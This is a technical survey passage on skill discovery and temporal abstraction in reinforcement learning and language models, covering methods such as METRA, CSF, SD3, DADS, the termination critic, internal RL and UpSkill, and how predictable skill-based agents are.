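These results are good evidence that rewarding distance can prevent skills in which the agent stands still. They are weaker evidence that METRA finds a wider range of behaviour in general, because coverage in four of the five environments was measured only by position, and METRA favours variety in position. In the two image-based locomotion environments, the floor's colour also varied with position, so the agent could infer its position from the image. With discrete labels, METRA learned some other behaviours, including a backflip and a static pose.

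### Can mutual information explain METRA's success?

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for "mutual information skill learning"), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that METRA's performance doesn't require the Wasserstein distance. They first point out that METRA's theory limits the change in φ to at most 1 in any single step, but its implementation applies one penalty to all steps together, which limits only the average squared change. When they trained METRA on the ant for 20 million steps, this average was 0.988, but some individual steps exceeded the limit. The distance between two vectors can therefore exceed the temporal distance between their states.

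They then compare METRA's objective for learning φ with a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and a step from s to s′. Writing Δ for φ(s′) − φ(s), the bound is

E[ Δ · z ] − E[ log of the average of exp(Δ · z′) over random labels z′ ]

The first term of the bound on mutual information rewards movement that matches the agent's own label, and the second penalises movement that would match random labels. METRA's objective has the same first term, but its penalty is on the squared length of the movement Δ. Zheng and colleagues prove that this penalty approximates the second term, apart from a constant. For a two-dimensional label of length 1 and a movement of length 1, the second term is about 0.236 and the approximation gives 0.25. METRA's φ is therefore close to what an agent would learn by maximising the bound.

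However, METRA's policy receives only the first term, Δ · z, as its reward. Zheng and colleagues call the omitted part the *anti-exploration term*. The table shows this term's effect when a movement points exactly in the direction of a two-dimensional label.

| Length of movement | Reward without the term (METRA) | Reward with the term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.18 |
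| 4 | 4 | 1.58 |

With the term, each doubling of the movement adds only about 0.4 to the reward, because a modest movement in the right direction already identifies the label fairly well. Without the term, doubling the movement doubles the reward.

#### Contrastive successor features

Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to design a simpler algorithm, contrastive successor features (CSF). It learns φ by maximising the bound on mutual information, with extra weight on the second term, and rewards the policy with Δ · z. To evaluate an action, it predicts the discounted sum of future changes in φ, then takes the dot product of this sum with the label z. The method extends the successor representation, which predicts future visits to states.

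In tests on the ant, METRA covered as much ground as before when Zheng and colleagues replaced its objective for φ with the bound on mutual information. But CSF failed to discover skills when they either restored the anti-exploration term to its reward or replaced Δ · z in the bound with other formulas.

The CSF paper compared CSF with METRA and four methods based on mutual information, using ten runs each on six tasks (METRA's five environments and Robobin, a manipulation task). CSF and METRA performed about equally well overall, although each did better on some tasks. They covered similar amounts of ground with the half cheetah and the humanoid. METRA was slightly better at reaching goals with the humanoid, while all methods reached goals about equally well with the half cheetah. When a controller chose among the skills to reach a goal with the humanoid or jump hurdles with the half cheetah,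 CSF and METRA did best, with mostly similar results.

The experiments support the claim that an agent can learn a good φ from mutual information. They don't rescue the original objective, since CSF failed when its policy also maximised mutual information. Zheng and colleagues describe the successful reward as a lower bound on one mutual information minus another:

I(S, S′; Z) − I(S, S′; Δ)

The second quantity measures how much Δ reveals about the step. Whether this counts as mutual information skill learning is partly a matter of terminology. In practice, METRA and CSF use the same form of reward, which adds up to the distance travelled in the direction of the label.

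### Results from 2025 and 2026

#### Keeping skills in separate regions

Xiao and colleagues stay closer to mutual information. Their method, SD3, estimates how often each skill visits each state and rewards a skill for visiting states that the others rarely do:

log [ λ d_z(s) / ( λ p(z) d_z(s) + Σ over other skills of p(z′) d_z′(s) ) ]

Here d_z(s) is the share of time that skill z spends in state s. With λ = 1, the average reward is exactly the mutual information. A larger λ reduces the penalty for overlap. For example, with two equally likely skills, a state that both visit equally often gives a reward of 0 when λ = 1 and 0.29 nats when λ = 2. A state that only one skill visits gives a reward of 0.69 nats in both cases.

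SD3 also gives each skill a bonus for states that it has rarely visited. In an environment with a small number of states, the bonus is roughly proportional to 1 / N(s, z), where N(s, z) is the number of times skill z has visited state s. The bonus counteracts the penalty for entering new states. The skills first separate, then expand into new areas until they overlap, and then separate again. In the maze, they travelled further from the start than DIAYN's or DADS's skills and were easier to tell apart than CIC's. But with a small bonus they didn't explore the whole maze, and with a large one the ends of their paths were scattered.

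Xiao and colleagues then tested 13 methods on 12 tasks from the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), four each for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robotic arm. Each agent trained for two million steps without a task reward and then for 100,000 steps with one. The table gives the average return for each robot over its four tasks, calculated from their results. BeCL is another skill discovery method, and DDPG is a standard learning algorithm, run here without unsupervised training.

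| | Walker | Four-legged robot | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 628 | 254 | 100 |
| DIAYN | 446 | 517 | 18 |
| CSD | 720 | 350 | 115 |
| METRA | 652 | 353 | 143 |
| CIC | 738 | 583 | 154 |
| BeCL | 708 | 720 | 135 |
| SD3 | 723 | 687 | 149 |

SD3's average was close to the best for all three robots, though not the highest for any of them. Its interquartile mean was 77.4% of an expert's score, slightly ahead of BeCL (75.4%) and CIC (75.2%) and well ahead of METRA (61.0%) and CSD (54.9%). Compared with no unsupervised training, DIAYN gave worse results for the walker and the arm but more than doubled the average return for the four-legged robot.

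METRA's weak results contrast with those in its own paper, where it covered far more ground than CIC. The use of joint readings instead of images doesn't explain them, since METRA also trailed CIC when the four-legged robot learned from images, reaching 53.5% of the expert score compared with CIC's 75.9%.

The two studies measured different things. Park and colleagues measured the ground covered by all the skills together, and let a controller choose among them. Xiao and colleagues picked a skill at random and fine-tuned it on each task. A METRA agent can lose much of its advantage when only one skill is fine-tuned, because each skill goes in only one direction, and tasks such as standing or flipping don't require the robot to reach distant places. Each team also ran its competitors' methods itself, so differences in implementation may have contributed to the different results.

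SD3's own results again suggest that mutual information alone is not enough. On the four-legged robot, SD3 performed poorly with λ = 1, even though it still had an exploration bonus, and much better with λ = 1.5 or more. It was also less sensitive than CIC to noise during unsupervised training, keeping 86% of its normal score on average over five runs, compared with 72% for CIC.

#### Using symmetry

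Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, keep METRA's reward but try to avoid learning the same behaviour several times. On an open floor, an ant that can run east should be able to run north by rotating the whole movement 90 degrees, but METRA has to learn each direction from experience. Their method, GISD, uses networks in which rotating both the state and the label rotates the action.

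This restriction provably doesn't reduce the best achievable Wasserstein objective if the environment's dynamics, the initial states, the distribution of labels and the measure of distance all have the same symmetry. The idea of the proof is that rotating an optimal solution gives another optimal solution, and averaging the state distributions of all the rotated versions gives a symmetric distribution that is just as good.

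Chang and colleagues compared GISD with METRA in two environments, one with an ant and one with a four-legged robot that learned from images. The ant's environment is symmetric under quarter turns. For the robot, they used left-right symmetry and recoloured the floor so that its appearance didn't break this symmetry. When they sampled 48 skills, GISD's covered a larger area than METRA's in both environments, and GISD needed less experience to do so. Its skills spread out evenly, while many of METRA's went in almost the same direction. A controller that used GISD's skills to reach goals also earned higher returns and learned faster.

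The study had only three to five runs per experiment and compared GISD with only one other skill discovery method, METRA. GISD also builds symmetry into both φ and the policy, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. The designer has to know the symmetry in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if something in the environment, such as a slope or a wall on one side, breaks that symmetry.

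## Options inside sequence and language models

The skill discovery methods described so far control simulated bodies, but the same ideas apply to language models. A language model produces one token at a time, so reinforcement learning can treat it as an agent whose state is the text so far and whose primitive action is the next token. A solution to a mathematics problem may take hundreds of these actions, and the reward often arrives only at the end.

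In a language model, an option is a value of a hidden variable z that influences the choice of tokens and stays fixed over many of them. The option policy is the model's distribution over the next token, given the text so far and z. The termination function determines when z changes. For example, z might have one value while the model sets up an equation and another when it starts checking the answer.

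A written plan is not an option in this sense. The model writes it with ordinary tokens, and the plan then becomes part of the state, but the model doesn't have to follow it. A tool call passes a request to an outside program, such as a calculator, and for the model the whole exchange is one action with one result. In some products, "skill" also means a stored file of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. Loading the file adds text to the state, but the model still picks every token with its usual policy.

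Some programs act as options. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes its skills from tools and instruction files because the skills are policies that act in the same environment as the language model that chooses them. One skill for the dungeon game NetHack fights a nearby monster. It makes a series of moves, reacts to what happens, and returns control to the language model, which is the policy over options, when the monster is dead or the player loses health.

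### Options hidden in an action predictor

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for options inside networks trained only to predict the next step. In their first environment, an agent on a seven-by-seven grid must step on coloured cells in a set order, and a wrong colour ends the episode. In the second, a simulated ant does the same on a four-by-four floor by controlling the torque at its eight joints.

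The networks learned to predict the actions and observations of expert agents without any information about which colour an expert was heading for, but a linear classifier could predict the expert's current subgoal from the grid network's activations. The classifier's accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% halfway through the network, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals.

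The subgoals could also be controlled. For each one, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a matrix U that changes the activations e in a middle layer:

e ← e + Ue

Switching on the right matrices in the right order made the networks complete longer sequences than any they had seen. This still required someone to label the subgoals, so the researchers added a second network, the metacontroller, which finds the controls and the switching times for itself. At each step it does the following:

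1. An encoder proposes a code z̃ of eight numbers. During training, the encoder receives the whole trajectory, including the future.
2. A gate β, between 0 and 1, mixes the proposal with the previous code: zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁.
3. A decoder turns zₜ into a matrix U, which changes the activations of the original network.

When β is 0 the old code stays in force, and when β is 1 the new one replaces it. The metacontroller learns to minimise

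− log p(expert's action) + α KL(distribution of z̃ ‖ standard normal)

summed over all steps, while the original network stays frozen. The second term puts a price on information about the future. If the gate is closed, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can match the normal distribution at no cost. The metacontroller therefore saves by switching rarely, provided that each code helps to predict many actions, as a code for the next subgoal does.

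After training, the gate was almost always close to 0 or 1, and it opened when the expert changed subgoals. This objective has no explicit penalty for switching, which option-critic needed to get options that last. The original network had to be frozen, because when both networks learned together, the gate opened only once, at the start, for most values of α.

#### Learning to choose codes

The encoder can't guide an agent as it acts, because it requires information from the future. Kobayashi and colleagues replaced it with a policy that picks a code from past activations alone, and trained this policy by reinforcement learning. They treat everything else, including the original network and the gate, as part of the environment. The policy picks a new code only when the gate opens. They call this *internal RL*.

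The test task on the grid had six subgoals in a row, up from three in the training data, and no two consecutive subgoals had appeared in that order during training. The ant had to reach four colours instead of three, and every transition was again new. The agent received a single reward for finishing the whole sequence.

Internal RL reached a high median success rate across 30 runs on both tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the same pretrained network one action at a time, failed to learn within a million episodes. Before fine-tuning, that network completed the sequence about once in a million attempts, so it had almost no successes to learn from. CompILE, an earlier method that divides unlabelled demonstrations into segments, also failed, as did the version in which both networks had learned together.

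In the most informative comparison, the gate stayed open at every step, so the agent picked a new code each time. This version also began with a high success rate, which suggests that random codes explore better than random actions even when they don't last. But it could not learn from its successes, so lasting codes seem to matter more here for credit assignment than for finding the first reward. Kobayashi and colleagues support this with a calculation showing that, for a trajectory with a single code, the noise in an action-by-action learning signal grows with the number of steps, while the noise in the signal for the code does not.

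The codes influence behaviour but do not fully determine it. Inserting a code for "go to blue" 30 steps into the ant's episode raised the share of episodes in which it reached blue from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, the success rate rose from 10% to 24%.

These networks were small, with six or eight layers, and none was a language model. The tasks consisted of repeated subgoals with clear boundaries, and the metacontroller was worse at finding them when the demonstrations were noisy. A proof or an essay may not divide into subgoals as clearly.

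### One label for a whole answer

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler approach, giving a language model a label at the start of an answer and keeping it fixed until the end. The purpose is to make repeated attempts at a problem differ more. This is useful when a program can check the answers, since only one attempt needs to be correct. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

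Variety can raise pass@k without improving the average attempt. If a model solves a problem half the time, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 75% of the time. If one label leads to a method that works 90% of the time and another to a method that works 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, but trying each label once produces at least one success 91% of the time.

The prompt begins with a strategy number z from 1 to 5. In addition to the reward for a correct answer, the model receives

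Σ over tokens of log [ p(token | z) / average of p(token | z′) over all five labels ]

where every probability also depends on the problem and the earlier tokens. For example, a token with probability 0.6 under its own label and 0.1 under each of the others has an average of 0.2, so it earns log 3, or 1.10 nats. DIAYN has to train a discriminator to guess the label, but here the model itself supplies all the probabilities.

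Shah and colleagues describe the average of this reward as an estimate of the mutual information between label and answer. It is in fact an upper bound, because the formula weights the five labels equally at every token, even after earlier tokens have revealed which one is in use. Suppose the model chooses among five words, and each label gives a different word probability 0.6 at every token. The average reward is then 0.38 nats per token, or 38 nats for 100 tokens, although the mutual information with five labels is at most 1.61 nats. The model can therefore keep earning reward for differences that add no information about the label.

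Those differences may also be superficial. Earlier methods hid the agent's actions from the discriminator, but in a written answer the actions are the result, so the discriminator can identify the label from a change of wording just as well as from a change of method. Shah and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the improvement in pass@k in terms of mutual information, but they assume that any label that changes the distribution of answers also changes the chance of success proportionately. A label that changes only the wording would violate this assumption.

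#### Results

The first test used a small network that receives three digits, chooses one as a target, and must combine the other two to make it. When trained only for correctness, the network solved 79.3% of problems whether it had one attempt or five. With the extra reward, it solved 39.0% in one attempt but 89.7% in five.

This shows a gain from variety, though not necessarily from complementary strategies. If all problems were equally hard, five independent attempts with a 39% chance each would succeed 92% of the time. The labels came to favour different arithmetic operations, but extra randomness could account for much of the gain. In a further test, a penalty for moving away from the original model also preserved variety. With that penalty, the label reward improved pass@k by about 3% for a weaker starting model, but even the best setting reduced it by 1.2% for a stronger one.

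Shah and colleagues then trained three language models on 2,000 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and tested them on 500 others. The table shows the change in pass@k compared with the original model, in percentage points.

| | Correctness reward | Label reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5–7B | +3.8 | +5.2 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1–8B | +2.8 | +0.8 | +3.6 |

Adding the label reward to the correctness reward raised Qwen's pass@k by 3.2 points, or 16 of the 500 problems. For Llama, the gain was four problems. The success rate on a single attempt did not fall. On the third model, a smaller one distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the correctness reward alone raised pass@k by 5.2 points, while the combination lowered it by 9.8.

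The most striking result is that Qwen improved without rewards for correct answers. But Shah and colleagues reported only runs that met their criteria for successful training, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. The benefit also did not carry over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the Llama model trained with labels did substantially worse than the original model.

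### Reasoning without writing the steps

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs*, want a language model to reason through a series of options instead of writing out each step, which is slow and expensive. They represent each option as a vector and replace the usual choice between stopping and continuing with one distribution:

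P(oₜ | sₜ, oₜ₋₁)

The model gives the probability of each option at every step, given the state and the previous option. An option lasts for as long as the model keeps selecting it. The learning algorithm, VMOC, rewards varied choices as well as task success, to prevent the model from using one option almost exclusively or switching options at every step.

The "homomorphism" in the title is a mapping from a detailed decision process to a simpler one that preserves rewards and transitions. For example, two mirror-image rooms could map to a single abstract room. Li and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the simpler process yields an optimal policy for the original. The guarantee applies only if the mapping preserves rewards and transitions, which training on text does not ensure.

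For reasoning, the model learns to compress the steps of written demonstrations into a set of option vectors. Li and colleagues call the result an "implicit chain of thought" and report competitive results on logical reasoning benchmarks. The demonstrations supply knowledge about how to break down a problem, so good performance alone would not show that holding an option over several steps helps. Skipping the written steps could also save computation even if each option lasted only one step.

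### Language models that supply options to another agent

A language model can also help to build options for a separate agent. In *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), a person describes five skills for NetHack, such as finding the stairs down or trading with shopkeepers. One language model compares pairs of game situations and picks the one that better fits a skill's description. A reward function r learns from these choices, using the rule

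P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [ exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)) ]

so that a difference of 1 in reward corresponds to a preference of about 73%. Another language model writes code for where each skill may start and when it stops. A neural network then learns the skills' policies by playing the game.

Given a new task in words, the second language model writes a program that chooses among the trained skills. Without further training, this agent outperformed existing methods, including ones trained on each task separately, on tasks such as reaching a particular place or visiting several places in order. However, the person had chosen skills that suited these tasks and had described how to alternate between them during training.

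In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the agent finds options and a language model labels them. A designer first lists facts for the agent to track, such as whether it has coffee. Each option starts from one combination of facts and stops when it reaches another. If an option begins with the agent holding coffee and ends with the coffee delivered, the language model labels it "act(coffee, office)". The agent can then reuse a stored policy with the same label.

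In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the language model gave one name to two options for moving between the same ladders, one with the key and one without, so the agent could reuse the movement instead of learning it twice. This works because carrying the key doesn't affect the route, but a shared name doesn't guarantee that. In the office task, the prompt listed the permitted names and explained the facts, so a short lookup table could have replaced much of what the language model did.

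### Separating duration from knowledge

These methods differ in how much of an option they contain.

| | Where it may start | How it picks actions | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Wherever the gate opens | Frozen network with a code added | When a learned gate opens |
| Shah and colleagues | At the start of an answer | Language model with a label in its prompt | At the end of the answer |
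| Li and colleagues | Anywhere | Learned policy that takes an option vector as input | When the model selects another vector |
| MaestroMotif | Where generated code allows | Learned policy | When generated code ends it |
| Yao and colleagues | Where the required facts hold | Learned policy | When the intended facts hold |
| Cupiał and colleagues | Anywhere | Supplied code | When the task is done or something unexpected happens |

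UpSkill keeps the same label throughout an answer, so its gains can't come from dividing the work into stages. MaestroMotif and the method of Yao and colleagues both have all three parts of an option, but people supplied much of what makes those options useful. Only the open-gate test by Kobayashi and colleagues removes the options' duration while keeping the demonstrations and the space of codes.

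Cupiał and colleagues' results show how hard the separation is in a larger setting. They gave 14 language models NetHack's primitive actions, a library of 78 skills, or both. Average progress through the game was 0.69% with primitive actions, 1.98% with skills and 1.88% with both. Skills also cut the average cost of an episode from $4.35 to $0.59, because the language model made fewer decisions. For two smaller models trained with reinforcement learning, the average gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times as large with skills alone as with primitive actions.

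The savings come directly from longer actions, but the better play may also come from the code's knowledge about how to explore and fight. The learning comparison gave each model the same number of updates, and a decision to use a skill can cover many game moves, so the agents with skills may also have seen more of the game. A fairer test of duration would let the language model consult the same code before every move but choose each move itself.

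## How predictable an agent with skills is

An agent that picks a skill makes fewer decisions than one that picks every move, which might make it easier to forecast. But "predictable" can mean that the agent's own model can predict where a skill will lead, that an outside observer, such as an engineer watching a robot, can do so without that model, or that either of them can predict which skill the agent will choose next. A robot that picks among its skills at random is hard to forecast even if each skill always ends where the robot's model predicts.

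### Training skills to have predictable results

DIAYN's discriminator guesses the label from the state, so it can succeed even if a skill's results vary widely. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, reversed the direction of the prediction. In their algorithm, DADS, a neural network called the skill dynamics predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the label z. The agent maximises the mutual information between the label and the next state, given the current state:

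I(S′; Z | S) = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, Z)

The first term again rewards variety across the skills, and subtracting the second rewards predictability within each skill. Suppose an agent on a grid can step to any of the eight surrounding cells and has four equally likely skills. All values are in bits.

| What the skills do | H(S′ \| S) | H(S′ \| S, Z) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All go to the same cell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
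| Each picks any of the eight cells at random | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Each goes to its own cell | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each picks at random between two cells of its own | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The last row shows that the objective doesn't always require predictable skills. Four labels allow at most 2 bits, and skills with random results can reach that limit if their results don't overlap. With eight labels the limit is 3 bits, and the agent can reach it only if each skill goes reliably to a different cell. The objective therefore favours predictable skills when there are so many that random results would overlap. DADS can draw its labels from a continuous range, such as all the points in a square, so a skill with scattered results will usually overlap with its neighbours.

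To turn the objective into a reward, one can write it as

E[ log p(s′ | s, z) − log p(s′ | s) ]

The agent knows neither probability. Replacing the first with the skill dynamics' estimate, q(s′ | s, z), gives a lower bound, for the same reason as with a discriminator. For the second, DADS averages q over L labels drawn at random:

r = log q(s′ | s, z) − log [ (1/L) Σ q(s′ | s, zᵢ) ]

Suppose there are four labels, and q gives the observed next state a probability of 0.8 under the current label and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 under the others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16 nats. If all four labels give 0.8, the next state is predictable but not distinctive, and the reward is zero. If the current label gives 0.1 and the others give 0.3 each, the reward is about −0.92 nats.

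With the averaging step, the reward no longer corresponds to a strict lower bound. The step also treats every skill as equally likely in every state, which Sharma and colleagues consider reasonable for walking skills that should work from anywhere.

On simulated robots, DADS favoured steady movement. The half cheetah learned several ways of running forwards and backwards, but the objective discouraged flips because their landings are hard to predict. The ant rarely turned over, and its position varied much less across repeated runs of the same skill than with DIAYN, even though both algorithms distinguished skills by position.

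### Planning with the forecasts

A DADS agent can use the skill dynamics to plan without training on the task. It simulates many sequences of labels, picks a promising one, runs its first label for a fixed number of steps and plans again. Sharma and colleagues tested this on an ant that had to reach various goals, and compared it with a leading model-based method of the time, which predicted the results of individual actions. The DADS agent stayed closer to the goal on average, even when the other model had trained on the same goal. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of predictable skills, because the two models also learned from different experience.

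In a second, more informative test, the researchers trained a controller to choose among frozen skills. It learned to reach goals with DADS skills but not with DIAYN skills, a difference they attribute to the greater variability of the DIAYN skills. With DADS skills, the controller did about as well as the planner but needed another 200,000 steps of experience for each goal.

Planning with DADS skills also worked for goals farther away than those used to train a competing policy, though it got gradually worse as the distance increased to 30 metres. The competing policy was trained on goals up to ten metres away along each axis, and its performance dropped sharply outside this range. These results come from simulations in 2019, mostly on one robot. Later methods such as METRA found skills that covered much more ground.

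The skill dynamics could also predict the ant's path. When skills were distinguished by position, the error in the predicted position grew more slowly than the ant's distance from its starting point.

### Options that end in predictable places

DADS skills run for a fixed time. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, instead train an option's termination function to make its final state predictable. The objective is to minimise

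H(X | o)

where X is the state in which option o ends, averaged over all the states in which it might start. Suppose an option starts in two places equally often, and ends in the kitchen from one and the hall from the other. Its entropy is 1 bit, even though anyone who knows the start can predict the end. The objective therefore favours options that end in the same place from everywhere.

To make an option more likely to end in state f, the algorithm adjusts the termination probability of each state x in proportion to

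P(x) [ 1(x = f) − P(f | x) ]

Here P(x) is the probability that the option ends in x, and P(f | x) is the probability that it ends in f if it is now in x. The expression is positive when x is f, so the option becomes more likely to stop there. It is negative in any other state from which the option could still reach f, so the option becomes less likely to stop early.

For example, an option might pass through state A, then state B, and always stop if it reaches state C. If it has a 50% chance of stopping at A and at B, it ends in A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy of its final state is 1.5 bits. If both chances are 10% instead, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81, and the entropy is about 0.89 bits.

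The option policies still maximise the task reward, but the termination function no longer compares the values of options. That comparison caused option-critic's options to shrink. In a four-rooms task with a goal that moved every 20 episodes, the new options mostly stopped in small regions. With a deliberation cost, option-critic's options tended to stop either everywhere or nowhere, and it earned less reward during learning.

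Harutyunyan and colleagues also built sets of four options with different destinations and degrees of randomness in where they stopped. Sets with more predictable endings generally produced better plans after ten sweeps of value iteration. But even options with random policies and random endings improved on primitive actions alone, so predictability was not the only source of the benefit.

The objective doesn't specify where an option should end. The algorithm tends to end an option in states it visits often, and several options can end in the same one. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) therefore uses a related objective that rewards diversity instead of predictability. An option that never stops is another problem, because it has no final state and the formula would give it an entropy of zero. This did not happen in the experiments, but Harutyunyan and colleagues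 have no general way to rule it out.

### How errors accumulate

Predicting options instead of steps reduces the number of predictions that have to be right. Suppose each one-step prediction has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The probability that all predictions are correct over 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the agent instead runs five options of 20 steps each, and each option prediction has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the probability that all five are correct is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

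The advantage disappears once an option's error rate passes about 18%, which is the chance of at least one error in 20 one-step forecasts. So an option model helps only if it predicts the option's result better than a chain of one-step predictions would. The option forecast also gives only five end points, without the steps between them.

Predicting the result directly might be more accurate. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) points out that a one-step model has two sources of error. The model is imperfect, and after the first step its input is also wrong, because that input is its own previous prediction. A model that predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions avoids these wrong inputs. DADS lacks this advantage because its skill dynamics predicts one step at a time. In its tests with sparse rewards, a plan consisted of four labels held for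 25 steps each, so the model had to make 100 predictions in a row.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a bound that depends on how much the environment amplifies them. If each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the total after H steps is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

After 100 steps, this is about 10ε if L is 0.9, 100ε if L is 1, and 2,600ε if L is 1.05. A small difference in stability therefore matters more than a moderate improvement in the model. A walking skill that corrects stumbles can keep L below 1. An option that reaches the same doorway from anywhere in a room does even better, because arriving there removes any earlier error in the agent's predicted position.

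#### Chaining option forecasts

To predict several options in a row, a model must describe the state in which one ends and the next begins. Klissarov and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this. A model can predict:

- **The full distribution of end states.** This preserves the most information but makes long plans expensive to search.
- **The average end state.** This is cheap but can be badly wrong. If a robot is equally likely to finish at the left or right door, its average position may be inside the wall between them.
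- **An abstract state, such as "in the kitchen".** Ordinary planning software can then search long sequences, but the model no longer knows where in the kitchen the robot is.

Option models reduce the accumulation of errors but do not eliminate it. They often learn their long-range predictions partly from their own earlier predictions, which can introduce a bias.

*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this bias while predicting full distributions. Its model takes a skill and predicts where the agent will be after a random number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, the jump lasts 20 steps on average. Training makes the predictions for long jumps consistent with those for short ones. The planner samples an end state for the first skill, uses it as the start of the second, and so on. On long navigation and manipulation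 tasks, planning this way gave an average relative improvement of 200% over planning with primitive actions.

That figure measures success at tasks, not the accuracy of forecasts. The method also doesn't predict how likely an agent is to enter a particular place during a run. Suppose a robot spends 10% of its time in a restricted room. It might pass through the room in every run, or spend one run in ten entirely inside it. The model would predict the same distribution of positions in both cases, although the chance of entering the room in a given run is 100% in the first and 10% in the second.

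#### Planning makes errors more likely to matter

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, which may be high only because the model's prediction is wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as a central risk of planning with an imperfect model. If the model greatly overestimates 5% of plans, a planner that compares 50 independent plans has a 92% chance of including at least one of these. A model that is right 95% of the time on ordinary behaviour may therefore be wrong much more often about the behaviour the agent chooses.

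### Cases that test a forecast

#### Unfamiliar states

A skill model learns from the states that its skills visit in training. The ant's skill dynamics did not take the ant's position on the floor as an input, so the same forecast applied anywhere on an open floor. But without some other sign of a wall, the model could not predict that the ant would hit one. Its forecast combined four bell curves of fixed width, so the model could represent greater uncertainty only by moving the curves apart or reweighting them.

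In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) trained a version of DADS on real four-legged robots for about 20 hours. The simulation didn't include the robots' cables and harness, whose pull depended on the robots' location, or possible collisions between two robots sharing the space. In 20 ten-second trials with randomly chosen skills, the robot travelled 2.17 metres on average and fell once.

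One fall in 20 trials is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true fall rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. The standard deviation in distance, 0.59 metres, combines differences between skills with variation within each skill, so the trials don't show how accurately anyone could have forecast what a particular skill would do. But the robot used its skill dynamics to navigate to a goal, so the forecasts were good enough for planning in that setting.

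#### Skills in an unusual order

Like DIAYN, DADS normally trains each skill only from the start of an episode. The planner switched skills every ten steps in most tests, but the ant still reached its goals. Skills that are less stable than walking could be harder to combine.

Sharma and colleagues suggest changing the skill label during training episodes so that each skill starts from more varied states, though this makes learning harder. When they changed the label at every step, the agent failed to learn useful skills. Testing every sequence of skills after training is also impractical, because twenty skills form 400 ordered pairs but 3.2 million sequences of five. Testing the pairs is enough only if earlier skills leave no lasting effect, such as a drained battery or a box in the way.

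#### Subgoals that the agent cannot reach

A planner may choose an unreachable subgoal that its model generated, such as a position inside a wall. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, finds that most agents that generate subgoals don't check whether they can reach them. Some subgoals are permanently out of reach and others only temporarily. In both cases the agent doesn't arrive, so an accurate model of what happens on arrival doesn't help.

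Zhao's remedy is a separate evaluator that learns to judge whether a subgoal is feasible, so that the agent can reject infeasible ones before acting. This significantly improved several kinds of planning agents. But the evaluator also learns from experience, so it too may make mistakes in unfamiliar states.

#### Predictable endings, unpredictable routes

Suppose a delivery robot always ends in the kitchen but takes one of two corridors with equal probability. Its final state has zero entropy, which fully satisfies the termination critic's objective, but its route has 1 bit of entropy. Someone who only wants the delivery can rely on the forecast of the final state, but someone standing in one of the corridors can't use it to predict whether the robot will come that way.

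DADS covers more of the route because it rewards predictable steps, but only for the parts of the state that its model predicts. If the model predicts only the robot's position, the robot's legs can move unpredictably without any direct penalty.

#### Moving to a new environment

A prediction such as "the door will be open" might still hold in another building, whereas "the agent will be at coordinates (4, 7)" means little there. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026), which reports research from 2018 to 2021, uses this idea. It describes states through predictions of outcomes that don't depend on the task, and defines skills in terms of these predictions. Skills learned from demonstrations made learning new tasks considerably faster.

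This supports the claim that skills can transfer, but a skill can be a useful starting point in a new environment even if the old forecast of its result is wrong. How states are described can also make forecasts worse. Vereecken and colleagues give an example in which an abstraction merges two states from which the same action leads to different places. The merged state doesn't contain enough information to predict the result.

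### What an outside observer can predict

An observer who has the label, the current state and a copy of the agent's model can make the same forecasts as the agent. With less information, the observer has to learn what each label does. DADS makes this somewhat easier, because the ant's direction of travel changed smoothly with the label. Someone who had watched a few skills could plausibly guess the direction of those in between.

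An observer who sees only the behaviour must first work out which skill is running. If a discriminator can do this accurately from the states the agent visits, then it is possible for an observer too, but an observer who recognises the skill may still not be able to predict its next step. In the last row of the grid example, the label can always be identified from the next cell, but someone who already knows the label has only a 50% chance of guessing that cell.

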